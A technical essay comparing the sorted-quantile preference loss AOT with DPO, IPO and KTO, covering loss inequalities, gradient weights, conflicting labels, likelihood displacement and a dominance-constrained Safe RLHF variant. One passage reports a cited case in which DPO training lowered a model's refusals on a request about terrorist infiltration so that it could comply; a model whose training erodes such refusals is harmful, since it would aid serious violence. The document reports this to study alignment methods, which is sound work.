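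A larger dataset would not remove two other limits. First, the theorem applies to the exact minimiser of a loss computed by sorting the full sample, but each gradient step in training uses a sorted batch of 35. Training therefore optimises the expected batch loss, which is higher than the full-sample loss and can have a different minimiser. Second, gradient descent on a neural network may not reach the minimum of either loss.

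The other limit is that the second part of Corollary 1 guarantees only that, with enough data, training will bring the violation under the plain squared hinge close to zero, and the reference policy already has zero violation without any data. Only the first part applies to the penalties that Melnyk and colleagues used in training. It compares the trained policy with the best policy in the class but does not establish how good that best policy is.

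### A bound from held-out data

Convexity gives a more useful guarantee. The expected batch loss is never below the population loss, so the average loss over held-out batches does not underestimate the true violation on average, for any number of parameters. The plain hinge is convex, so the same holds for the total shortfall $D$ from the definition of almost dominance.

Suppose 2,100 held-out pairs fill 60 batches of 35, and the average shortfall is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. If we allow two standard errors, $D$ is at most about 0.7. The surplus $S$ equals $D$ plus the difference in means, so if the chosen log-ratios average at least 20 higher than the rejected ones, $D/S$ is at most $0.7/20.7$, or about 0.034. The chosen responses would almost dominate the rejected ones at the 0.034 level. An untrained model could not pass this test by default, because its shortfall and surplus are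 both zero and the ratio is undefined.

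## How the sorted loss differs from DPO, IPO and KTO

AOT demands less than DPO. Satisfying DPO's inequality on every pair is enough to meet both of AOT's dominance requirements, whereas a model can meet the unpaired requirement with nearly all its pairs in the wrong order. Melnyk and colleagues motivate AOT by arguing that methods trained on pairs "do not imply an alignment on the distributional level", but this is wrong as a statement about what the methods require. The AOT and DPO losses differ in how they treat pairs that are not yet in order.

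### Pairwise order and dominance

DPO training usually leaves some pairs misordered, so a fairer test of the claim allows for them. Let $\delta$ be the share of pairs in which the chosen log-ratio is lower than the rejected one. If a chosen log-ratio is at or below some threshold $t$, then either its rejected partner is at or below $t$ too, or the pair is misordered. Writing $F_+$ and $F_-$ for the shares of chosen and rejected log-ratios at or below a threshold,

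$$F_+(t)\le F_-(t)+\delta\quad\text{for every } t.$$

A model that orders nearly all pairs correctly also comes close to satisfying stochastic dominance. If it misorders 5 percent of pairs, the share of chosen log-ratios below any threshold can exceed the share of rejected log-ratios below it by at most five percentage points.

Nothing similar holds in the other direction. Suppose a hundred chosen responses have log-ratios of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the rejected ones have 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 99.5. The chosen list is ahead by 0.5 at every rank, so it dominates. Now suppose the chosen response with log-ratio 1 answers the same prompt as the rejected one with 1.5, the chosen 2 goes with the rejected 2.5, and so on, which leaves the chosen 100 with the rejected 0.5. Ninety-nine of the hundred pairs are in the wrong order. (All hundred could not be, because dominance implies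 that the chosen mean is at least as high.)

AOT may still reduce the violation of dominance further than DPO does, because it minimises that violation directly. On held-out pairs, Melnyk and colleagues found a wider gap between chosen and rejected quantiles for AOT than for DPO or KTO at every percentile. But a wider gap is not evidence that the other models fail to achieve dominance. Doubling all of a model's log-ratios would also widen every positive gap, without putting any more pairs in the right order.

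### The inequality between the losses

For a batch of $n$ pairs, let $d_i$ be the difference between the chosen and the rejected log-ratio on prompt $i$. This is also the difference between the trained and the reference margin. Matching each item with the one from its own prompt is one possible coupling, and for a convex penalty $h$ no coupling has a lower average penalty than the sorted one. Hence, for both variants of AOT,

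$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(d_i).$$

With the logistic penalty, the right-hand side is the DPO loss. In the batch of four prompts from the section on sorting, the differences $d_i$ are 2, −3, 8 and 4. With beta at 0.1, the penalties are 0.598, 0.854, 0.371 and 0.513, and their average, the DPO loss, is 0.584. On the same batch, the unpaired AOT loss is 0.566 and the paired AOT loss is 0.573.

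All three figures describe the same model, so the lower loss shows that sorting removes part of the DPO penalty, not that the model is better. The inequality also means that a low DPO loss guarantees approximate dominance. The share of quantiles at which dominance fails is at most the logistic AOT loss divided by $\log 2$, and the DPO loss is at least as large as the AOT loss. A DPO loss of 0.07 on a set of pairs therefore means that dominance fails at no more than about 10 percent of that set's quantiles.

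Raheja and Pochhi write DPO, IPO and SLiC as a single pairwise loss with different convex functions (logistic, squared and hinge, respectively). AOT can use any of these functions but changes which numbers it subtracts.

### The push on a misordered pair

The derivative of the logistic penalty determines how strongly a training step pushes each response. The table gives $\sigma(-\beta x)$ for the four prompts, where $x$ is the gap the loss assigns to the response.

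| Prompt | Difference $d_i$ | DPO, both responses | Unpaired AOT, chosen | Unpaired AOT, rejected | Paired AOT, both responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

DPO gives the most weight to prompt 2, the only misordered pair, and almost twice as much as it gives to prompt 3, where the chosen response is already well ahead. Unpaired AOT weights the prompts almost equally, with prompt 2 slightly below average. Paired AOT falls between the two but still gives prompt 2 the most weight, because that prompt's trained margin of −1 is matched by rank with a reference margin of 0.

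The two AOT variants also differ in the direction of their updates. Paired AOT trains on margins that contain both log-probabilities for a prompt, so, like DPO, it always pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force, and only the size of the push changes. Unpaired AOT can push the two by different amounts, and on prompt 3 it lowers the rejected response more strongly than it raises the chosen one.

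### How quickly the losses diverge

These differences are small at first. For small $\beta x$, the logistic penalty is close to its earlier quadratic approximation, whose last term is $\beta^2x^2/8$. The average of $x$ does not depend on the matching, because it is always the mean of $u$ minus the mean of $v$. The constant and linear terms therefore cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other, which leaves the squares:

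$$L_{\text{DPO}}-L_{\text{AOT}}\approx\frac{\beta^2}{8n}\left[\sum_i(u_i-v_i)^2-\sum_i\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)^2\right].$$

Expanding each square gives $u^2$, $v^2$ and $-2uv$. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the sums of $u^2$ and $v^2$ cancel too:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}-L_{\text{AOT}}\approx\frac{\beta^2}{4n}\left[\sum_i u_{(i)}v_{(i)}-\sum_i u_iv_i\right].$$

In the unpaired variant of the example, sorting raises the sum of products from −11, when matched by prompt, to 19. The formula then gives a difference of $0.01/16\times30\approx0.0188$, close to the true value of 0.0183. In the paired variant, sorting raises the sum from 18 to 36, so the formula gives 0.0113, and the true difference is 0.0109.

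The bracket divided by $n$ is the amount by which sorting raises the covariance of the two lists. If the lists have standard deviations $s_u$ and $s_v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ when matched by prompt, the difference in loss is at most about $\beta^2s_us_v(1-\rho)/4$. The difference disappears when prompts with high chosen log-ratios also have proportionally high rejected ones, since sorting then hardly changes the matching. For uncorrelated lists with standard deviations of 20, and $\beta$ at 0.01 as in the experiments of Melnyk and colleagues, the bound is 0.01, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. With standard deviations of 100, the formula gives 0.25, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable but indicates that the methods differ noticeably by then.

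The gradients separate at a similar rate. For a small gap $x$, the push on a response, $\sigma(-\beta x)$, is about $1/2-\beta x/4$, so changing the response's partner changes the push by $\beta/4$ times the distance between the two partners. DPO matches the chosen response on prompt 2 with a rejected log-ratio of 2, and unpaired AOT matches it with −4. This distance of 6 changes the push by 0.15 at beta 0.1 and would change it by 0.015 at beta 0.01.

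Paired AOT can stay identical to DPO for longer. Two trained margins swap order only when their changes from the reference margins differ by more than the gap between those reference margins. Until a swap occurs in a batch, each trained margin is matched with its own reference margin and the loss equals DPO's. Reference margins tend to be far apart when responses differ a lot in length, so the two losses may be identical for a noticeable part of early training, especially with small batches.

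### IPO and its fixed target

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Policy Optimization (IPO) in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives their two reasons. The reward that DPO implicitly optimises may not lead to a good policy for the preference probabilities themselves, and removing the separate reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so DPO may end up with a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO instead maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy $\mu$, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This leads to the loss

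$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(s_\theta(x,y_+)-s_\theta(x,y_-)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right].$$

The objective has the same form as the standard one, with the probability $p(y\succ\mu)$ of beating $\mu$ as the reward. The optimal difference in log-ratios between two responses $y$ and $y'$ is therefore $[p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)]/\tau$. To estimate it from pairs drawn from $\mu$, one can fit the difference $g$ by least squares to a label worth $1/\tau$ if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses. Each pair can be read in both directions, with the winner first or the loser first. Averaging the two squared errors gives

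$$\tfrac12\left[\Big(g-\frac1\tau\Big)^2+(-g-0)^2\right]=\Big(g-\frac1{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2},$$

where $g$ is now the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss.

IPO compares each pair with a fixed target and narrows gaps that are too wide. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5. In the example batch, the IPO loss is 20.75, and a sorted version with the same target has a loss of 5.75. On prompt 2, the derivative of the squared penalty is −16 for IPO. In the sorted version, it is −4 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. On prompt 3, IPO reduces the difference of 8 towards 5, while the sorted version increases it. How responses are matched matters much more with a squared penalty than with the logistic one, because the squared penalty's slope keeps growing with the violation, while the logistic penalty's slope levels off at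 $\beta$.

IPO's parameter $\tau$ is written as $\beta$ in *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) and as $\lambda$ in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025). Raheja and Pochhi multiply the gap by $\beta$ and set the target to 1, which doubles the target gap from $1/(2\beta)$ to $1/\beta$. With the parameter at 0.01, the target gap rises from 50 to 100. Melnyk and colleagues' least-squares penalty has a target gap of 0.01 at the same setting, so their comparison of penalties did not test a sorted IPO.

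### KTO and its shared reference point

KTO compares each response with a number that is the same for the whole batch, and so it needs no matching at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy. With both classes weighted equally, which is the default, the loss on a response with log-ratio $s$ is

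$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(s-z_0)\big)\ \text{ if chosen},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s)\big)\ \text{ if rejected}.$$

Computing the KL divergence properly would require sampling new responses during training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat the resulting estimate, $z_0$, as a constant when computing gradients.

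Melnyk and colleagues describe KTO as comparing chosen responses with the average reward of rejected ones, and rejected responses with the average reward of chosen ones. This differs from KTO's published default. If their KTO baseline followed this description, its scores are weak evidence of how standard KTO performs.

Ideally for KTO, every chosen log-ratio would be far above $z_0$ and every rejected one far below it. Every chosen response would then have a higher log-ratio than every rejected one, even across prompts. This is stricter than DPO's requirement, which is stricter than AOT's. Suppose one prompt has log-ratios of 5 (chosen) and 4 (rejected) and another has 1 and 0. The chosen log-ratio is higher in both pairs and the chosen list dominates, but no single threshold separates 5 and 1 from 4 and 0. Because $z_0$ is never negative, KTO also favours chosen responses that have become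 more likely than under the reference policy. The DPO and AOT losses don't change if every log-ratio falls by the same amount.

KTO combines this strict ideal with the mildest treatment of failures. Its push on a response is proportional to $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the response's distance from the reference point $z_0$. The push is strongest at $z_0$ and tends to zero on both sides. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has halved once a response is about 18 away from $z_0$, even on the wrong side, where DPO's push grows towards its maximum. The KTO penalty is also not convex, so if AOT used it, sorting would no longer be guaranteed to find the matching with the lowest total penalty.

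Like AOT, KTO depends on how many examples are processed together. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation recommends at least four per step and warns that a large effective batch does not make up for poor estimates of $z_0$ in the small batches that make it up. Unlike the library's AOT options, the trainer accepts data with one response per prompt. It also splits paired datasets automatically.

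### Labels that contradict each other

Ignoring pairs might help when labels are unreliable. Consider a prompt with two responses, A and B, where a share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefer A. Let $g$ be the log-ratio of A minus that of B. The expected DPO loss is

$$p\log(1+e^{-\beta g})+(1-p)\log(1+e^{\beta g}),$$

which is lowest at $g=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\beta$. As $g$ grows, the minority labels push back harder, until they balance the majority.

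For unpaired AOT, A makes up a share $p$ of the chosen list and $1-p$ of the rejected list. After sorting, B is matched with B at a share $1-p$ of quantiles and A with A at another $1-p$. Only the remaining $2p-1$ match A with B, so the loss is

$$(2p-1)\log(1+e^{-\beta g})+2(1-p)\log2.$$

This loss keeps falling as $g$ grows. The minority labels weaken the push but never reverse it, because sorting matches the responses in those pairs with identical responses from the majority pairs. KTO behaves similarly while $z_0$ stays fixed, since its expected push is always upwards on A and downwards on B. IPO's loss is lowest at $g = (2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The table gives the best value of $g$ with $\beta$ and $\tau$ at 0.1.

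| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | Unpaired AOT | KTO, fixed $z_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | no limit | no limit |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | no limit | no limit |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | no limit | no limit |

Paired AOT has the same loss as DPO in this example if the trained model and the reference policy prefer the same response.

Whether the missing limit is an advantage depends on why the labels conflict. If 10 percent of annotators clicked the wrong button, the model should learn that A is better, and unpaired AOT does not fit the errors. If 40 percent of people really prefer B, DPO still leaves B some probability, whereas unpaired AOT would drive it towards zero. A real batch seldom contains the same prompt twice, so the calculation applies to groups of similar prompts that the model treats alike. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, so the gap stays finite.

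Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labels contradict each other and the majority prefers A to B, the best DPO policy still gives B the higher probability if the reference policy favours B strongly enough. With 60 percent of labels for A and beta at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which isn't enough if the reference policy favours B by 100 to 1. They contrast this with KTO, whose update raises the likelihood of A relative to B. The comparison is uneven because it uses DPO's final policy but only a single step of KTO, and the first step of DPO also favours A.

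KTO neglects responses far on the wrong side of the reference point, whether they are mislabelled or are hard examples that the model needs to learn from. The KTO paper acknowledges that this can cause underfitting and suggests a lower beta and more epochs to limit it. Unpaired AOT still pushes on every response, but good results on some prompts can make up for bad results on others. If the misordered pairs were concentrated in one subject, such as medical questions, the sorted loss could be low even though the model preferred the worse answer on most of those questions.

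### Evidence on ranking and pairing

DPO often fails to put pairs in order, which weakens the advantage of its stricter demand. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models give the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On a validation set with several raters per pair, four widely used fine-tuned models, two of them trained with DPO, did so on only 40 to 42 percent of pairs, or 53 to 54 percent after adjusting for length. At the median setting of beta, perfect optimisation would have given more than 90 percent without the length adjustment. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly.

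This ranking accuracy depends on whether the trained margin is positive, whereas DPO measures change from the reference margin, so a model can fully satisfy the DPO objective and still have low ranking accuracy. If the reference margin on a pair is −50, training must raise it by more than 50 to reverse the order. At beta 0.1, the DPO loss on that pair would fall below 0.007 before the order reversed. At beta 0.01, the loss would still be 0.47 at that point, so a low beta leaves far more incentive to reverse the order.

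Under paired dominance, the trained margins dominate the reference margins, so the share of margins below zero cannot be larger than it was before training, and ranking accuracy cannot fall. Unpaired dominance does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the log-ratios are 0 (chosen) and 1 (rejected) on one pair and 3 and 0 on the other, so the chosen log-ratios dominate. If both reference margins were 0.5, the first margin would fall to −0.5 and ranking accuracy would drop from 100 to 50 percent.

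Ranking accuracy is an imperfect target. Chen and colleagues found that it rises with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output, only while the model is close to the reference policy. Further away, the two move in opposite directions. A loss that ranks fewer pairs correctly could therefore still produce better text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of pairing. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback with several losses and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

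| Loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with a logistic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO still clearly beats DPO when it is trained on only one response per prompt, which removes all pairing and half the data. Its advantage on these tests seems to come from the shape of its penalty rather than from ignoring pairs, because the version in the last row also ignores pairs but uses DPO's logistic penalty, and it scores close to DPO. AOT normally uses the logistic penalty too, so the result gives little reason to expect that dropping the pairing will by itself improve a model or do much damage. However, the result comes from one base model, and AOT's matching by rank differs from KTO's use of a single reference point.

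A direct test would swap a known share of the labels in a paired dataset, train models on it with DPO and both AOT variants, and count the pairs each model misorders in clean held-out data. If the calculation for contradictory labels holds for real models, unpaired AOT should lose less accuracy than DPO as the share of swapped labels grows, and paired AOT should behave more like DPO.

### Optimal transport between tokens

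Two later methods also use optimal transport, but neither requires one distribution of rewards to dominate another. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTPO, which matches the tokens of a chosen response with those of its rejected partner according to the distance between the model's internal representations of them. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight in the sum that makes up the log-ratio, and OTPO then applies DPO's ordinary pairwise loss. *PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to an existing loss, which can be DPO's or AOT's. This term is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the model's distribution over tokens and a target distribution built from how much more often each token occurs in preferred than in non-preferred answers. To make the problem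 one-dimensional, PLOT places each token on a line according to the length of its embedding vector, so tokens with unrelated meanings count as identical if their vectors are equally long. The added term penalises deviations from the target in both directions, whereas a dominance penalty such as the hinge penalises only shortfalls.

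## From dominance on stored responses to dominance on the model's own outputs

AOT, like DPO, trains only on responses already in the dataset and generates none during training. If the chosen log-ratios dominate the rejected ones, training has favoured the chosen responses over the rejected ones, but the model's own answers may not be good.

Suppose the reference policy gives a chosen and a rejected response a probability of 0.05 each, and all other responses together 0.9. Training lowers the chosen response to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.001. The log-ratios are −1.6 and −3.9, so dominance holds, but the model now writes other responses 98.9 percent of the time, and the data contain no judgements of those.

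Real stored responses are often hundreds of tokens long, and a model almost never reproduces one word for word, before or after training. Their log-ratios are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the model writes. A model that favours good stored responses may also have learned to write good ones, but confirming this requires evaluating its own outputs.

### The height of the reward curves

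Melnyk and colleagues open their paper with quantile plots of the rewards on a paired test set. For each of AOT, DPO and KTO, one curve shows the chosen responses and another the rejected ones. Melnyk and colleagues discuss the gap between the two curves. The height of the curves also matters, because the reward is a log-ratio, and a negative value means training made a response less likely.

The reward axis seems to run from −1,000 to 0. If the plotted rewards are log-ratios, as the paper's definitions suggest, the chosen responses lost probability, perhaps a lot, under all three methods. For example, a log-ratio of −500 on a 500-token response would mean each token became, on average, about 37 percent as probable as before.

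The plot may instead show plain log-probabilities, which also tend to lie between −1,000 and 0 for long responses. In that case, its negative values would not imply a fall. Melnyk and colleagues give no figures for the level of the curves, so the size of any fall under AOT, DPO or KTO is unreported. The average chosen log-ratio for each method would show it.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Researchers call it likelihood displacement when the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability while the gap between them grows. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to several papers from 2024. Pal and colleagues were among the first to report it, and Razin and colleagues named it.

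*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts a harmful example from Razin and colleagues, in which a user asks how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma-2B-it initially refused. DPO training then lowered the probability of refusals, and the model could end up complying.

The DPO loss permits displacement because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Jian and colleagues show how a gradient step can produce it. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by $c\,(g_+-g_-)$, where $c$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, beta and the size of the push. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

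$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_+)\approx c\,\big(\|g_+\|^2-g_+\!\cdot g_-\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_-)\approx c\,\big(g_+\!\cdot g_--\|g_-\|^2\big).$$

The first change minus the second is $c\,\|g_+-g_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap in log-probability cannot shrink. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_+\cdot g_-$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm. Responses that share most of their wording tend to have similar gradients, because the same parameters produce both.

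Here is an example with two parameters, three possible responses and $c=0.1$.

| Response | Probability | Gradient | Change in log-probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.50 | (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | (2, 1) | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| Other | 0.40 | (−1.75, −0.25) | +0.2 | 0.48 |

The third response gains the probability that the other two lose and becomes the most likely of the three, although no preference label includes it. The gap in log-probability grows by 0.2, but the gap in probability shrinks from 0.40 to 0.38. This is a counterexample to Jian and colleagues' claim that the gap in probability cannot shrink either.

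The gradient for the rejected response tends to grow during training, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is larger for unlikely tokens. Consistent with this, when Jian and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO, the log-probability of chosen responses rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of rejected responses fell throughout.

In another experiment, they asked the same model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They labelled five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the wrong ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the answer they had left out.

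Part of the reason is how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and a gradient step on their scores pushes the last one down. The step raises each of the other scores in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token's score rises most. After normalising, the log-probabilities change by +0.225, −0.175, −0.225 and −1.325 times the step size, so only the most likely token gains probability. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in 2025. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises their finding that the push on rejected responses dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position.

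*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen responses. For responses drawn from the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0.$$

This identity holds for any trained policy, including one trained with AOT. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses must fall if those responses are typical of the reference policy, for instance because that policy learned to imitate them. If both responses in each pair are draws from the reference policy, only their combined average must fall. If the chosen average exceeds the rejected average by $G$, the chosen average is $G/2-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which can be positive.

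When labels conflict, DPO can also lower the probability of a response that someone chose. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty when a chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* combines DPO with ordinary training on the chosen responses. In that study, the rejected reward fell to −14.2 while the chosen reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. The study had no run without the extra term, so it does not show how far the chosen reward would otherwise have fallen. Jian and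 colleagues also add training on example answers, and a penalty that applies when the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one.

Other methods weaken or redirect the push against rejected responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to weaken it. *ACPO* (2026) treats the two responses asymmetrically in models that handle images and text, and kept the reward for chosen responses steady while DPO's declined after step 1,000. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* tests small changes to the parameters and favours those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the model's output scores.

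In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) change the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If $t$ is a response's trained probability divided by its reference probability, the KL divergence is the average of $t\log t$ over the reference policy, and $t\log t$ is smallest at $t=1/e$. They show that the DPO loss is also consistent with a flawed objective in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, moving probability to it from a stored response doesn't reduce the expected reward, and it lowers the penalty as long as the stored response has $t$ above $1/e$. At the optimum, every stored response therefore has at most 37 percent of its reference probability. This shows that the DPO loss allows displacement, but not that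 training must produce it.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. This replaces the log-ratio $\log t$ in the loss with $(\log t)/t$, which penalizes a chosen response more and more as it loses probability. They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit posts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred summary, and report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO on standard benchmarks. As a side effect, the new loss doesn't reward making a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as before, because $(\log t)/t$ is largest at $t=e$. For a long response, that is a very small change.

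Stopping displacement does not reliably make a model better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO with variants of it on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per method. DPO-Positive scored 3.85 points higher than DPO. Cal-DPO, which calibrates the implicit reward to keep the chosen response's reward from declining, scored 2.40 points higher. Neither difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

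*PVminerLLM2* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to extract information from patients' words, using pairs of responses that differ by only small edits. Before preference training, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was about 77 percent. It fell to 72.4 percent with DPO-Positive, 70.2 with DPO and 66.8 with Cal-DPO. The paper's own method reached 81.4 percent.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on AOT or published how its chosen log-ratios change during training. The formulas give no reason to expect AOT to avoid the problem. Before the first update every log-ratio is zero, so with the logistic penalty, DPO and both variants of AOT take the same first step on a given batch. After that, each gap in the sorted loss still pushes a chosen response up and a rejected response down with equal weight, so the total upward and downward weights in a batch stay equal.

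An easy remedy would be to penalise chosen log-ratios below zero, which amounts to requiring that they dominate a distribution concentrated at zero. Even then, the requirement would apply to stored responses rather than to the model's own outputs.

### A constraint on generated text

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply dominance to the model's own outputs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on Safe RLHF, which uses human preferences to train a reward model that scores how helpful a response is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. Safe RLHF then maximises the average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost below a limit $\tau$. An average can hide rare but severe harm, so Chittepu and colleagues want the whole distribution of costs to be lower than the reference policy's.

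Let $C_\theta$ and $C_{\text{ref}}$ be the costs of responses that the trained policy and the reference policy write to random prompts. Low costs are good, so the trained policy is safer in the sense of dominance if each of its cost quantiles is at most the reference policy's. Define the total improvement and the total deterioration as

$$S=\int_0^1\big(Q_{C_{\text{ref}}}(p)-Q_{C_\theta}(p)\big)_+dp,\qquad D=\int_0^1\big(Q_{C_\theta}(p)-Q_{C_{\text{ref}}}(p)\big)_+dp.$$

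RAD solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\ge\kappa.$$

Dominance requires $D=0$, but the constraint only puts a lower bound on $S$. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint while making the worst outcomes much worse, as in this example with five equally likely costs.

| Rank | Reference cost | Trained cost | Improvement | Deterioration |
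|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −30 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −20 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Average | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

With $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, this policy passes. Its average cost is higher than the reference policy's, and its worst cost is ten times as high.

Safe RLHF would reject it. The fall in average cost is $S-D$, so requiring a fall of at least $\kappa$ means requiring $S\ge\kappa+D$, which is stricter than $S\ge\kappa$. Chittepu and colleagues found that the reference policy's average cost was about zero and set $\tau=-10$ for Safe RLHF to match $\kappa=10$. At these settings, every policy that satisfies Safe RLHF's limit also satisfies the unweighted RAD constraint, so the dominance constraint as written is weaker than the limit on average cost that it replaces.

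Chittepu and colleagues state that $D$ typically approaches zero as training converges, but report no values. An upper limit on $D$ would enforce dominance directly. AOT's hinge penalty does the equivalent because it measures shortfalls rather than improvements.

### The transport term and the training loop

The improvement $S$ is a transport cost, by the same theorem that AOT uses. The cost of matching a trained cost $x$ with a reference cost $y$ is $(y-x)_+$. RAD raises this transport cost until it reaches $\kappa$, whereas AOT lowers its own. Chittepu and colleagues smooth the problem with an entropy term of strength 0.01 and solve it with the Sinkhorn algorithm. Sorting would give nearly the same gradient with respect to the quantiles, by the envelope argument that justifies AOT's fixed ranking.

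In each training step, the policy generates two responses to every prompt in the batch, and the reward and cost models score them. RAD then collects the costs from all GPUs to compute quantiles over the whole batch, whereas AOT apparently computes them from one GPU's share. Solving the transport problem for the two sets of quantiles gives the derivative of $S$ with respect to each trained quantile.

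The sampled costs depend on which responses the policy writes, so backpropagation through them is not possible. RAD uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled response more or less likely according to its score. The score of a response with cost $c$ is its reward, minus the KL penalty, plus

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\mathbf 1(c\le q_i),\qquad a_i=-\frac{\partial S}{\partial q_i},$$

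where $q_1,\dots,q_N$ are the trained policy's cost quantiles and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To reduce noise, RAD compares each response with the other response to the same prompt. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while $S$ is below $\kappa$ and falls once $S$ is above it.

Without the entropy term, $a_i$ is $1/N$ at quantiles where the trained policy is already better than the reference policy and zero where it is worse. In the example, the five responses get safety bonuses of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 times $\lambda$. These bonuses would be the same if the worst cost were 11 rather than 100, because they depend only on each response's rank.

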